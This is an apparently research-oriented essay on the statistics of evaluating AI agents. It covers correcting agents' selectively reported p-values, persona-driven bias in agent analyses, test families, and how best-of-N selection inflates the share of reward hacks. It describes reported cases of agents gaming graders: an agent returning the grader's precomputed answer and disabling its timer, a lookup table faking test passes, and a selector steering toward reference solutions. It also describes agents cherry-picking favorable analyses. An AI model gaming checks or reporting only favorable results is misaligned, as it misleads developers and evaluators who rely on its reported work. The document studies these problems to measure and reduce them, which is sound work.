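An agent, unlike a human analyst, can be reset and made to choose again. Gunsilius and colleagues use this in a method they call selective replay. Suppose that the agent reported an analysis with p-value *u*. The researchers draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's finished code on each. This sorts the subsamples into favorable ones, where the code gives a p-value of *u* or less, and unfavorable ones. Then they start the agent afresh on subsamples of both kinds, with the original prompt, and record how often it arrives at the same analysis. If it does so on a share *a*₁ of the favorable subsamples and *a*₀ of the unfavorable ones, the corrected p-value is:

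$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1 + (1-u)\,a_0}$$

This follows from Bayes' rule and the fact that a valid p-value falls at or below *u* with probability *u* when the null hypothesis is true. If the agent picks the analysis equally often whether or not the result looks good, *a*₁ and *a*₀ cancel and the p-value stays at *u*. If it picks the analysis only when the result looks good, *a*₀ is zero and the corrected p-value is 1.

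In one application, a fictional pro-immigration think tank gave Luna survey data from 46 countries and asked for the most compelling finding on immigration and support for welfare. Luna ran the same regression on six outcomes and kept the one with the clearest negative estimate (*p* = 0.0123). In the replays, it chose that analysis again on 79 of 500 favorable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavorable ones. This gives a corrected p-value of 0.030, so the evidence for the finding is weaker but still statistically significant.

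On the simulated trials, the correction cut Luna's false findings from 98% to 5.1%, but it also reduced the power to detect real effects. When the researchers gave the program data with a true effect that a test fixed in advance would have detected 79% of the time, the replay test detected it 49.5% of the time. Each correction took hundreds of replays, and on 19 of 99 datasets no replay reached the original analysis again, so there was nothing to estimate. The method also assumes that an agent chooses on a small subsample roughly as it would on the full data.

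Counting the tests and correcting for them would take less computation than replaying the agent on shuffled data, and some agents do so unprompted. Sol counted 26 specifications in the minimum-wage data and applied a standard correction, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. But the count depends on the data. It ranged from 12 to 1,252 in 200 replays with shuffled treatment, and the agent reported 129 distinct analyses across them. A valid correction has to cover every analysis the agent might have reported on other data, which is more than 26. Correcting for only 38 tests would already raise 0.027 to 1, whereas replay gave a p-value of 0.053. A fixed list of options would not help much either. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of 1,120 items recovered from one set of agent analyses fell outside the taxonomy researchers had prepared.

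### Steering the analysis, or only the verdict

A user can push an agent's choices in a preferred direction without asking for anything improper. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs on four disputed questions and told all of them to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and reported one of the 100. On immigration and welfare, 42 human teams had analyzed the same data, and the estimates of teams with opposing views differed by 0.028 on average. The estimates of agents with opposing beliefs differed by 0.020, or 72% of the human gap. Some of the gap between agents remained after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any relationship.

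The personas barely differed in the first round. The differences grew as the agents chose what to try next, and grew further when they chose what to report. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they checked. A reviewer who sees only the reported analysis has little to object to, because the bias shows only when that analysis is compared with the other 99 analyses. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

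Miao and colleagues propose comparing a reported result with the results of other analyses. Their "agentic bootstrap" has agents with varied beliefs generate thousands of analyses and discards those that fail review. The reported result's *m*-value is twice the share of the remaining analyses that are at least as extreme in the same direction. Of the human teams' results, 13.5% had an *m*-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from this pool. The *m*-value depends on which personas the agents are given, so adding a more extreme persona can make an extreme result look ordinary. It also cannot replace a corrected p-value, because a result can be typical of all the analyses and still be a chance pattern in the data.

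The persona effect may not hold for newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced it with Sonnet 4.6, but with Sonnet 5.5 and Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief. Explicit requests to find support, however, have changed results. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets with five personas, ranging from a skeptic to one openly encouraged to look for support. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two extremes. An auditing model rejected over half of the runs by the support-seeking personas and fewer than a quarter of the others, but support rates still differed between personas among the runs that passed.

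Counting tests would miss one form of this bias. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each analyze the immigration data 20 times. Stating a belief in the prompt did not measurably shift either agent's estimates or verdicts. They then told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The number of Claude Code's verdicts supporting the hypothesis rose from 2 to 18 out of 20, while its estimates hardly changed. Codex's rose from 3 to 5. They attribute the jump to Claude Code dropping its decision rule, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. This explanation fits the written conclusions, where the number that quoted a rule fixed in advance fell from ten to two. It fits the plans less well, because eight of the 20 still contained a rule and at least six of those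 eight runs supported the hypothesis anyway.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, prevents selection instead of correcting for it. Vaccaro argues for extending it to experiments on AI agents, which would include measurements of misbehavior. As a demonstration, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to make estimates closer to an irrelevant number seen beforehand, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and data handling. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have picked three models that all showed anchoring and presented them as a robustness check.

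In Vaccaro's template, researchers specify the exact model version, the full prompts, the sampling settings, the rule for handling refusals and, if a model does the scoring, its version and prompt. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried during piloting. If they plan to adapt the design as they go, they write down the rule, such as switching to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. Someone measuring a per-attempt rate makes all of these choices and also decides how many attempts to run and what the judge should count as a violation.

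Some economists have objected that preregistration makes little sense for an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro answers that the low cost is the reason to preregister, since the expense of human subjects used to discourage people from rerunning a study until it worked. A dishonest researcher could still run every version first and preregister the one that worked, but would have to lie outright when disclosing pilots. Claude Code's unused decision rules also suggest that a plan only helps if someone compares the report with it.

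Researchers can also avoid selection by reporting every result. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, had agents re-estimate the main claims of 324 papers under 62,409 combinations of defensible choices. One agent fixed the options and the method of inference before any other agent estimated an alternative. On average, the published effect kept its sign and reached *p* < 0.10 in 25% of the combinations. No agent chose which combinations to report, so the 25% needs no correction for selection.

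### Objections to correcting at all

Some researchers reject corrections even for ordinary tests. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) credits the clearest objection to Rothman, the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology*. In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), Rothman objected that reducing false positives means missing more real effects. Rothman also held that routine correction assumes a "universal null hypothesis", in which chance is the first explanation for anything observed, whereas empirical research assumes that nature follows regular laws. *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* adds that correction makes the meaning of a finding depend on how many other tests the researcher ran. Savitz and Olshan (1998), in *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons*, would seldom use hypothesis tests in the first place.

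Bonferroni's correction, the simplest, divides the significance level by the number of tests. As Frane points out in a reply to the critics, it limits the chance of any false rejection even if only some of the null hypotheses are true, and it permits a separate conclusion about each. The complaint about a universal null hypothesis is therefore based on a misreading of what the corrections do. Corrections do cause some true effects to be missed. On 49 simulated datasets with a true effect, 30 of the findings survived under the corrections that Sol applied or neglected to apply, while 39 survived under the replay method. But without correction, the simulations with no effect would have had a false-finding rate of 54% to 98%, which seems too high to accept.

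*Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) proposes replacing the separate tests with a multilevel model, which estimates all the effects together and pulls noisy estimates toward one another. *Generics in science communication* (2026) cites this argument, together with preregistration, as a reason for making no further adjustment. But a multilevel model only accounts for the comparisons included in it. If an agent tries 300 analyses and reports only one, there are no other estimates to pool with it.

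The same idea helps estimate misbehavior rates on many tasks with few attempts at each. Suppose the rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19, so that they average 5% and most are low. A task with two misbehaviors in five attempts has a raw rate of 40%, but its pooled estimate is (1 + 2)/(20 + 5), or 12%. A task with none in five gets 4% instead of zero. However, these estimates are only as good as the assumed distribution. The uneven agent described earlier misbehaves half the time on a tenth of tasks and never on the rest. For that agent, even one misbehavior shows that the task's rate is 50%, so an estimate of 12% after two misbehaviors would be far too low.

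These objections concern what to conclude from data, so they don't help someone whose agents act on real systems. If a company runs more attempts, its agents will make more deletions, whether or not it adjusts its p-values.

### What belongs in the family

A family is the set of tests over which a researcher wants to limit errors. There is no general rule for choosing it. Shaffer, in *Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, notes that large social surveys need some control of errors because their results affect laws and budgets, but that controlling errors over every possible comparison is impractical. A reasonable compromise is to treat the tests that inform a single decision as one family.

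With agents, the family could be a task, a user, a day or a whole deployment. The following figures assume independent attempts, a per-attempt rate of one in 10,000, and users who each run ten attempts a day:

| Family | Attempts | Expected misbehaviors | Any-of-N rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, tried 20 times | 20 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| One user for a year | 3,650 | 0.365 | 31% |
| A company with 1,000 users, for a day | 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
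| A deployment with a million users, for a day | 10 million | 1,000 | practically 100% |

All four rows describe the same agent, so a developer who reports risk per task could truthfully quote 0.2% for a product that misbehaves a thousand times a day.

The natural family is the set of attempts for which one person bears the loss or makes the decision. Someone deciding whether to give an agent access to their mailbox should consider their own year of use, however many other people use the product. The developer who releases the agent is responsible for every user's attempts. An any-of-N rate of 5% requires a per-attempt rate of about one in 71,000 for one user's year, and about one in 195 million for a single day of the whole deployment. Setting either target doesn't change what the agent does, and the second is so strict that nobody would adopt it for most kinds of harm.

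### Harms that add up and harms where one is decisive

The choice of family matters much less for harms that add up. If the agent in the table issues a wrong refund of $40 each time it misbehaves, the deployment loses $40,000 a day on average. Each company's expected loss is the sum of its users' expected losses, and the total is the sum across companies. Calculating the expected loss requires only *Np* and the size of each loss.

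The statistical equivalent is the per-family error rate, the expected number of false rejections. Frane describes it as a stricter standard than the family-wise error rate, because the chance of at least one error cannot exceed the expected number of errors. Likewise, a developer who keeps *Np* below 5% also keeps the any-of-N rate below 5%, even if the attempts depend on one another.

If the first occurrence of an event does all the harm, *Np* can greatly overstate the risk. For example, once an agent has published a private encryption key, publishing it again does not make it any more public. The any-of-N rate is the right quantity in such cases, so the developer has to decide which attempts belong to the family and find out how strongly they depend on one another.

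Many harms fall between those where one event is decisive and those that add up. For example, the harm from deleted files adds up until the agent deletes the only backup. Over the same 20 attempts at one task, the uneven agent can be compared with an agent whose rate on every task equals the uneven agent's average. The uneven agent is much safer if one event is decisive, and the two are equally bad if harms add up. But if a company can repair one or two incidents at a time and would be overwhelmed by ten, the uneven agent is worse, because when it misbehaves at all, it tends to do so about ten times.

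## Keeping the best of many attempts

A developer who runs an agent 20 times on the same bug usually keeps only one result. If the other 19 attempts ran on separate copies of the code and touched nothing else, the remaining risk is that the kept result is a reward hack. That risk depends on how the developer chooses the result and on whether hacks score higher than honest work.

### Accepting the first attempt that passes

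Suppose the developer runs attempts one after another and accepts the first that passes the grader. On a given task, each attempt hacks the grader with probability *h* and passes honestly with probability *s*. Assume that attempts are independent and that every hack passes. For the developer to accept a hack on attempt *k*, the first *k* − 1 attempts must fail and attempt *k* must be a hack. This has probability (1 − *h* − *s*)^(*k*−1) × *h*, and adding it up over *N* attempts gives

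$$P(\text{accepting a hack}) = \frac{h}{h+s}\left[1-(1-h-s)^N\right]$$

The part in brackets is the probability that the developer accepts anything at all. Dividing by it leaves the hack share, the fraction of accepted attempts that are reward hacks:

$$\text{hack share} = \frac{h}{h+s}$$

The share of accepted results that are hacks doesn't depend on *N*. With *h* = 1% and *s* = 20%, it is always 4.8%. The chance of accepting a hack rises from 1% with one attempt to 4.3% with ten, and levels off at 4.8%, because more attempts make it likelier that the developer accepts something at all. The same holds if the developer runs all *N* attempts and picks at random among those that passed.

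Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this argument about wrong programs in general. They had models solve short programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark and graded the programs with the benchmark's own tests. Then they checked the passing programs against a much larger set of hidden tests. Models with lower accuracy on a single attempt also had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the benchmark's tests. Since resampling cannot reduce that share, some of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. These models are old now, and most wrong programs are not hacks, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on why a bad attempt passes.

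### Why the hack share can still rise

The hack share stays constant on each task, but it can rise with *N* across a set of tasks. Suppose that half of a developer's tasks are easy, with *s* = 20%, and half are hard, with *s* = 0.1%. The agent hacks on 1% of attempts at both kinds. The hack share is then 4.8% on the easy tasks and 91% on the hard ones, where almost no other attempts pass.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks with an honest result | Tasks with a hack | Hack share |
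|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% | 1.0% | 9% |
| 10 | 43.6% | 6.9% | 14% |
| 100 | 50.7% | 32.8% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 52.2% | 47.8% | 48% |

With one attempt per task, 95% of the accepted results come from easy tasks. With 100 attempts, the easy tasks have all produced a result and more of the hard tasks have too, so the easy tasks' share falls to 60%. Going from 10 attempts to 100 raises the pass rate from 51% to 83%, but nearly four in five of the additional results are hacks. Someone who watched only the pass rate might conclude that the extra attempts had been worthwhile.

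The closest parallel in statistics is a rising false discovery proportion, the fraction of a study's rejections that are false (its expected value is the false discovery rate). A researcher who tests well-motivated hypotheses first and speculative ones later can run every test at the 5% level and still see this proportion rise, because a smaller share of the later hypotheses describe a real effect. The agent's extra attempts have a similar effect because they go mostly to tasks it is unlikely to pass honestly.

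Some evidence suggests that real tasks have this structure. Stroebl and colleagues observed that problems requiring many attempts tend to be harder, and that harder problems yield more false passes. When they penalized each false pass and ignored the compute used, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that solutions accepted by an automatic check but rejected by a manual one were more common on harder benchmarks, and that sampling more solutions did not eliminate them. The example may understate the problem, because it keeps *h* the same on both kinds of task, whereas Thaman found that models hacked more often on harder versions of the same tasks.

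### When hacks get the highest score

Many graders give a number instead of a pass or a fail, such as the speed of a program. The developer can then use best-of-N, which means drawing *N* attempts and keeping the one with the highest score. If hacks outscore all honest work, a single hack among the *N* attempts is enough to win, so the developer keeps a hack with probability

$$1-(1-h)^N$$

The chance of keeping a hack is again the any-of-N rate. Throwing away the other attempts doesn't protect the developer, because the rule throws away the honest ones. With *h* = 1% and 100 attempts, the developer keeps a hack 63% of the time, even on the easy tasks, where honest passes are 20 times as common as hacks. Over the whole mixture, the hack share is 76%, compared with 39% when the developer accepts the first pass.

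If honest solutions outscored hacks instead, a hack would win only when no attempt passed honestly. On an easy task, that happens 1.3% of the time with ten attempts and practically never with 100. So more attempts can make a winning hack nearly certain or nearly impossible on the same task, depending on whether the grader scores hacks above or below honest solutions.

METR's 2025 evaluations contain clear examples of hacks that outscored honest work. In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its solution found and returned the correct answer that the grader had already computed, and disabled the synchronization that the grader needed to measure time. The program appeared to run almost infinitely fast, a score that no honest program could have beaten.

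METR used this tendency to look for hacks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, by manually inspecting runs with unusually high scores. It found hacks in three families of tasks, then read every run in those families and found many more. Many attempted hacks had failed and so had not produced high scores. METR could not use this method on HCAST, another set of tasks, because scores there were capped at 1 and a hack could score no higher than a good honest solution.

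A developer using best-of-N on the RE-Bench tasks would have kept the runs that METR set aside as suspicious. METR found hacks in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, but they were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench. METR suggests the difference may be because the model could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, though the tasks were also harder and the surrounding software was different. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run, so no rule for choosing among those runs could have avoided a hack.

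Capping the score removes part of the problem. If the best hacks can only tie with good honest solutions and the developer breaks ties at random, the hack share on an easy task with 100 attempts drops from 63% back to 4.8%. But the cap has to be low enough for honest solutions to reach it, so the score no longer separates good solutions from excellent ones.

### The winner's curse

A hack that outscores every honest attempt is an extreme case of a general problem with imperfect scores. A score reflects an attempt's true quality plus some error, so choosing the highest score favors errors that raise the score as well as high quality. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

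The winner's curse alone does not make the chosen attempt worse. Suppose that each score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and follow standard normal distributions. The best-scoring of 100 attempts then scores about 3.5 points above average, half from quality and half from error. The score overstates its quality, but the attempt is still about 1.8 points better than average, and the best of 1,000 would be better still. Wahi (2026) gives a simpler case in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. If every attempt's score is too high by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, so best-of-N picks the same attempt as it would with an error-free score.

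Quality eventually declines when bad attempts are concentrated among the highest scores. On the easy task with hacks at the top, best-of-N returns an honest solution if no attempt is a hack and at least one passes honestly. The probability of this is 0.99^*N* − 0.79^*N*, which is 20% with one attempt, peaks at 83% with 14, and falls to 37% with 100 and 5% with 300. The score of the chosen attempt keeps rising even as quality falls, a pattern researchers call overoptimization.

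Khalaf and colleagues set out to prove that such curves turn at most once, so that as *N* grows, expected quality can only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking," although it allows for steady improvement. They also state it too broadly, for any bounded measure of quality. Suppose an attempt is good if its score is in the bottom half or between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles, and bad otherwise. The chance that best-of-N returns a good attempt is then 0.5^*N* − 0.9^*N* + 0.999^*N*. It falls from 60% with one attempt to 39% with three, rises to 95% with 50, and falls to 37% with 1,000, so it turns twice. The conclusion holds if average quality turns at most once as the score rises. This covers the usual worry, that a score is informative up to some point and misleading beyond it.

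Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how bad the decline can get. They compared the response that best-of-N returns with the responses of some better way of answering the same prompt. If scores run from 0 to 1, the expected shortfall in true quality is, up to a constant factor, at most

$$\frac{C\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

once *N* is large enough. Here *C* is large if the model seldom produces responses as good as the ones in the comparison, and *ε*² is the mean squared error of the score over the model's ordinary responses. The first term shrinks with *N* because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second grows because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a response that the score gets badly wrong.

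The square root arises because a large but rare error adds little to an average. If one response in *N* has an error of *ε*√*N* and the rest have none, the mean squared error is only (1/*N*) × (*ε*√*N*)² = *ε*², yet a sample of *N* will probably contain that response. For example, suppose 1% of attempts are hacks, and a grader is perfect except that it scores hacks 1 instead of 0. Its mean squared error is 0.01, so *ε* is 0.1, which sounds small. But with 100 attempts, *ε*√*N* is 1, the full range of the scale.

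Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the shortfall grows in proportion to *ε*√*N*, apart from logarithmic factors, so no better proof could remove the second term. These are worst cases, and the theorem does not establish how often real graders come close to them. A grader whose errors are unrelated to its highest scores would do much better than the bound. Even with the ideal number of attempts, the best general bound on the shortfall for best-of-N shrinks only as fast as *ε*^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves *ε*. At *ε* = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

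### Choosing less greedily

If the highest scores are the least trustworthy, a developer can use soft best-of-N, which doesn't always choose the top-scoring attempt. It draws *N* attempts, scores them, and picks one at random, favoring higher scores. An attempt with score *r* gets weight e^(*λr*), and its chance of being picked is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Every attempt has the same chance at *λ* = 0, and the method approaches ordinary best-of-N as *λ* grows.

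Suppose nine of ten attempts are honest and score 0.8, and the tenth is a hack that scores 1. Best-of-N always picks the hack. Soft best-of-N picks it 86% of the time with *λ* = 20, 23% with *λ* = 5, and 10% with *λ* = 0. But smaller values of *λ* also make poor honest attempts more likely to be picked, and at zero the choice is random, which is no better than running the agent once. With a pass/fail grader, soft selection can't help, because a hack that passes gets the same score as an honest pass and therefore the same weight.

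Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They set the score equal to true quality except among the highest-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. When they reversed it for the top 5%, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10% higher true quality than best-of-N with roughly 50 or more responses, so the method can correct the kind of error it was designed for. In a more realistic experiment, they trained small reward models (models that predict how highly people would rate a response) on preference data with a quarter of the labels wrong. In runs where best-of-N first improved and then declined, soft selection maintained the best quality. In other runs, the score conflicted with quality from the start, and the best setting was *λ* = 0, which ignores the score.

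The right *λ* depends on where the score stops being reliable. Khalaf and colleagues find *λ* with an algorithm that needs a sample of responses whose score and true quality are both known. For an agent's work, people or hidden tests would have to check a sample of attempts. If hacks occur in 0.1% of attempts, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none, and the algorithm would then set *λ* as if even the highest scores were reliable.

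Huang and colleagues propose a method that separates the amount of sampling from the amount of trust in the score. It first draws *N* responses and uses them to set a cutoff. Responses that score below the cutoff get zero weight, and above it the weight rises linearly with the score, at a slope set by a single parameter. The method then goes through responses one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and stops at the first acceptance. Because the weights have a maximum, the method can raise a response's single-draw probability by at most a fixed factor, however large *N* is. If that maximum is ten, a hack that appears in 1% of attempts is selected at most about 10% of the time, even with a million attempts.

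On grade-school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N and the new method with up to 8,192 responses per problem. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N made Microsoft's small model Phi-3-Mini 5.6% less accurate than with a single response. The new method made it 0.9% more accurate, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N improved accuracy by 13.1% and the new method by 12.4%. The new method is therefore useful mainly when the reward model is poor. These results use the best setting of the steepness parameter for each case, which a developer would not know in advance.

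Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that this approach holds back all unusual responses equally, including good ones. They instead lower each response's score according to how unfamiliar the response looks. A reward model computes its score from internal numbers, called features, that it produces as it processes a response. They train a second, smaller network to predict those features, using ordinary responses from the same language model. The smaller network's prediction error is small on responses like those it was trained on and large on strange ones. When choosing among *N* responses, they subtract a multiple of this error from each score and keep the response with the highest adjusted score.

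With 512 responses per problem from a small Llama model, plain best-of-N answered 71.5% of the grade-school problems correctly, down from a peak of 79.3% with fewer responses. With the penalty, it answered 81.1% correctly. Enlarging the smaller network made its feature predictions more accurate but the selections slightly worse, because it also predicted well on strange responses.

On harder problems, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked better than either plain best-of-N or the penalized score. With 512 responses on BigBench-Hard, a difficult set of reasoning tasks, plain best-of-N was right 1.7% of the time, the penalized score 11.0%, and the most familiar response 22.1%. The most familiar response also did best on a set of competition mathematics problems, by a smaller margin. On these tasks the reward model's score did more harm than good, and the penalty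 helped mainly by reducing that score's influence. In the example that Yu and colleagues examine most closely, the penalty also lowered the score of a wrong answer that had ignored the required format, so some of the improvement may come from favoring well-formatted responses.

For agents, the penalty's weakness is that familiar behavior can still be dishonest. The smaller network learns from the model's own output, so if an agent hacks in a third of its attempts, the network is trained on hacks too, and they would get little or no penalty. An ingenious honest solution might get a large penalty. The penalty is suited to hacks that are rare and look strange, which are also the ones that would appear only with a large *N*.

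### Longer searches by coding agents

The theory covers independent responses and a fixed score, but agents can also revise their work after seeing test results. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studies this on 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent sees a written specification and tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests check the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking by the gap between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

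Software repeatedly asked the agent to improve its program, using one of three strategies. One revised the latest version each time, another saved the version with the best visible score, and the third, called AIDE, branched from the most promising version so far. Nearly all combinations of agent and strategy eventually passed almost all the visible tests. The typical gap never closed as the search went on, and it widened in several settings. The gap among the worst tenth of runs often widened too.

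One run shows how keeping the best score can go wrong. Asked to build a C compiler, OpenAI's Codex wrote a real one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs and printed their expected output. AIDE kept the table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Most of the gap arose because agents built features that worked separately but not together. Deliberate exploits like this one were much rarer. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because its features didn't work together. Zhao and colleagues count such cases as reward hacking, though they say the agent was not deliberately hacking. The gap is therefore closer to the share of wrong programs in Stroebl and colleagues' experiment than to a rate of deliberate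 hacking.

The gap also widened under the strategy that kept revising and never compared versions, so selection was not the only cause of the growth. With Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points under all three strategies. An agent that sees which tests failed can fit its program to them step by step, even if nothing chooses among its attempts. Making the visible tests more like the hidden ones cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but raised it by 25 points on the compiler.

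### Choosing each step of an attempt

Another approach is to choose among possible next actions during a single attempt. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. At each turn, one model proposed four or eight candidate actions, and a second, more capable model chose which one to run. Pass rates rose. For example, the weaker of the two agents tested went from 47.5% to 55.2% when it proposed eight candidates.

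To check that the improvement was genuine, a judge examined all 2,300 passing attempts, with access to the tests and the reference solutions. It found 17 hacks:

| Candidate actions per turn | Passing attempts | Hacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 | 4 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 931 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 939 | 4 | 0.4% |

The hacks included ending a program early to skip the step that would have crashed, and copying a fix from a newer version of the software online. In one attempt, the selecting model steered the agent toward a hack. It picked an action that tried to reach the benchmark's public code, reasoning that the expected answer was probably there, and then kept choosing actions that led to the reference solution.

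### Choosing a robot's movements

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, found that bad choices became more common as *N*, the number of movements a robot chose from, increased. They used a simulated robot arm on 60 tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate without touching a nearby hand. At each decision, a model proposed up to 75 short movements. A second simulation predicted the result of each and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring movement. The researchers deliberately added errors to this second simulation, either by misplacing objects by about 10 centimeters or by making the arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

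They then counted the decisions in which the robot made an unsafe movement that the flawed simulation had predicted to be safe. As the number of candidates increased from 5 to 75, the count rose from 95 to 161 with misplaced objects, from 17 to 50 with an arm that responded too weakly, and from 16 to 42 with one that responded too strongly. Part of the increase with misplaced objects may come from leaving out decisions in which no candidate looked safe, since these are more common with fewer candidates.

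The robot nevertheless became slightly safer overall. Across all 60 tasks and the three kinds of error, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 reduced the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1% and raised the share completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. With an accurate simulation, the share with a violation would have fallen to 4.5%. The extra candidates gave the robot more truly safe movements to choose from, but errors in the score cancelled most of the benefit.

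The paper's most striking results come from individual tasks. In one that involved placing a banana, violations rose from 40% to 80% when the number of candidates increased from 5 to 50. Khattar and colleagues say they chose these tasks because they showed stronger effects, but that selection is itself a multiple comparisons problem. Each percentage comes from ten runs, so violations rose from four to eight. The p-value would be about 0.17 even if the researchers had picked this task in advance, and they had 60 tasks and three kinds of error to pick from.

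Soft best-of-N with 75 candidates reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% when the arm responded too weakly and from 9.5% to 7.2% when it responded too strongly. It made less difference with misplaced objects, and no single setting worked best for all three kinds of error. Adjusting the relative weight of safety and progress helped on some tasks but made both outcomes worse when the arm responded too weakly.

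### Why the studies found different things

| | Zhao and colleagues | Bhandari and colleagues | Khattar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What increases | Revisions of a program | Candidate actions per turn, up to 8 | Candidate movements per decision, up to 75 |
| What chooses | Visible tests, in two of three strategies | A more capable model | A simulation with deliberate errors |
| What counts as bad | Passing visible but not hidden tests | A hack in a passing attempt | An unsafe movement predicted to be safe |
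| Change with more search | Gap persists and often grows | No growth detected | Growth for all three kinds of error |

None of these studies tests the simple case in which a developer draws *N* complete, independent attempts and keeps the one that the grader scores highest. They differ most in what makes the selection. In the robot study, the flawed score chose the movement directly, so any error in a movement's favor made that movement more likely to be chosen. In the Terminal-Bench study, the selecting model had no access to the grader's score. Bhandari and colleagues had instructed it to look for genuine progress, and a model following that instruction may well pass over an action that tampers with the tests. Its errors also differ from the grader's, so an action that one overrates won't necessarily be rated highly by the other.

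The range of *N* also matters, because a rare error is much less likely to appear among eight candidates than among 75. Khattar and colleagues also made sure that their score had errors to find, whereas a Terminal-Bench task may have no workable hack.

The Terminal-Bench study also had little statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose that eight candidates per turn had doubled the rate of hacks, from 0.9% to 1.9% of passing attempts. With 430 attempts in one group and 939 in the other, an ordinary test at the 5% level would have detected this only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would have required about 2,500 passing attempts in each group. Even that figure assumes the attempts were independent, which is doubtful because 11 of the 17 hacks came from just four of the 89 tasks. The data do rule out a very large effect. If hacks had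 become eight times as common, the judge should have found around 70 with eight candidates per turn, but it found four.

Selection by score can even coincide with less reward hacking. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an algorithm repeatedly rewrote the software around an agent and kept versions according to a numeric grade. The researchers measured reward hacking on a different kind of task, writing fast programs for graphics chips, and found that later versions hacked less than earlier ones. They could not tell which rewrite was responsible. The algorithm chose between versions of the agent, and each version had to do well across many tasks, so a trick that fooled the grader on one task would have helped less than it does when a developer picks the best of *N* attempts at that task.

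## Controlling the chance of any error across many behaviors

Evaluators usually test an agent for many kinds of misbehavior before a release. Suppose an evaluator tests for 40 behaviors, such as editing the grader or deleting files outside the task. For each one, the null hypothesis is that the behavior occurs in at most 1% of attempts, and rejecting it raises an alarm. If all 40 null hypotheses are true, the tests are independent, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, then the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. Statistical corrections for multiple tests apply directly to these alarms because each alarm is a conclusion drawn from data, rather than an act of misbehavior such as deleting a folder.

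### Bonferroni, Šidák and Holm

With Bonferroni's correction, the evaluator rejects a null hypothesis only if its p-value is at most 0.05/40, or 0.00125. The proof adds up the separate chances of error. With *m* tests at an overall level *α*, of which *m*₀ have a true null hypothesis,

$$P(\text{any false alarm}) \le m_0 \times \frac{\alpha}{m} \le \alpha$$

*Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) explains that the proof requires only that each p-value is valid, which means that when a null hypothesis is true, its p-value is 0.00125 or less at most 0.125% of the time. The tests can depend on one another in any way. If only ten of the 40 null hypotheses are true, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most 1.25%, so the correction is stricter than necessary.

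Šidák's correction starts from the formula for independent tests and solves it for the threshold:

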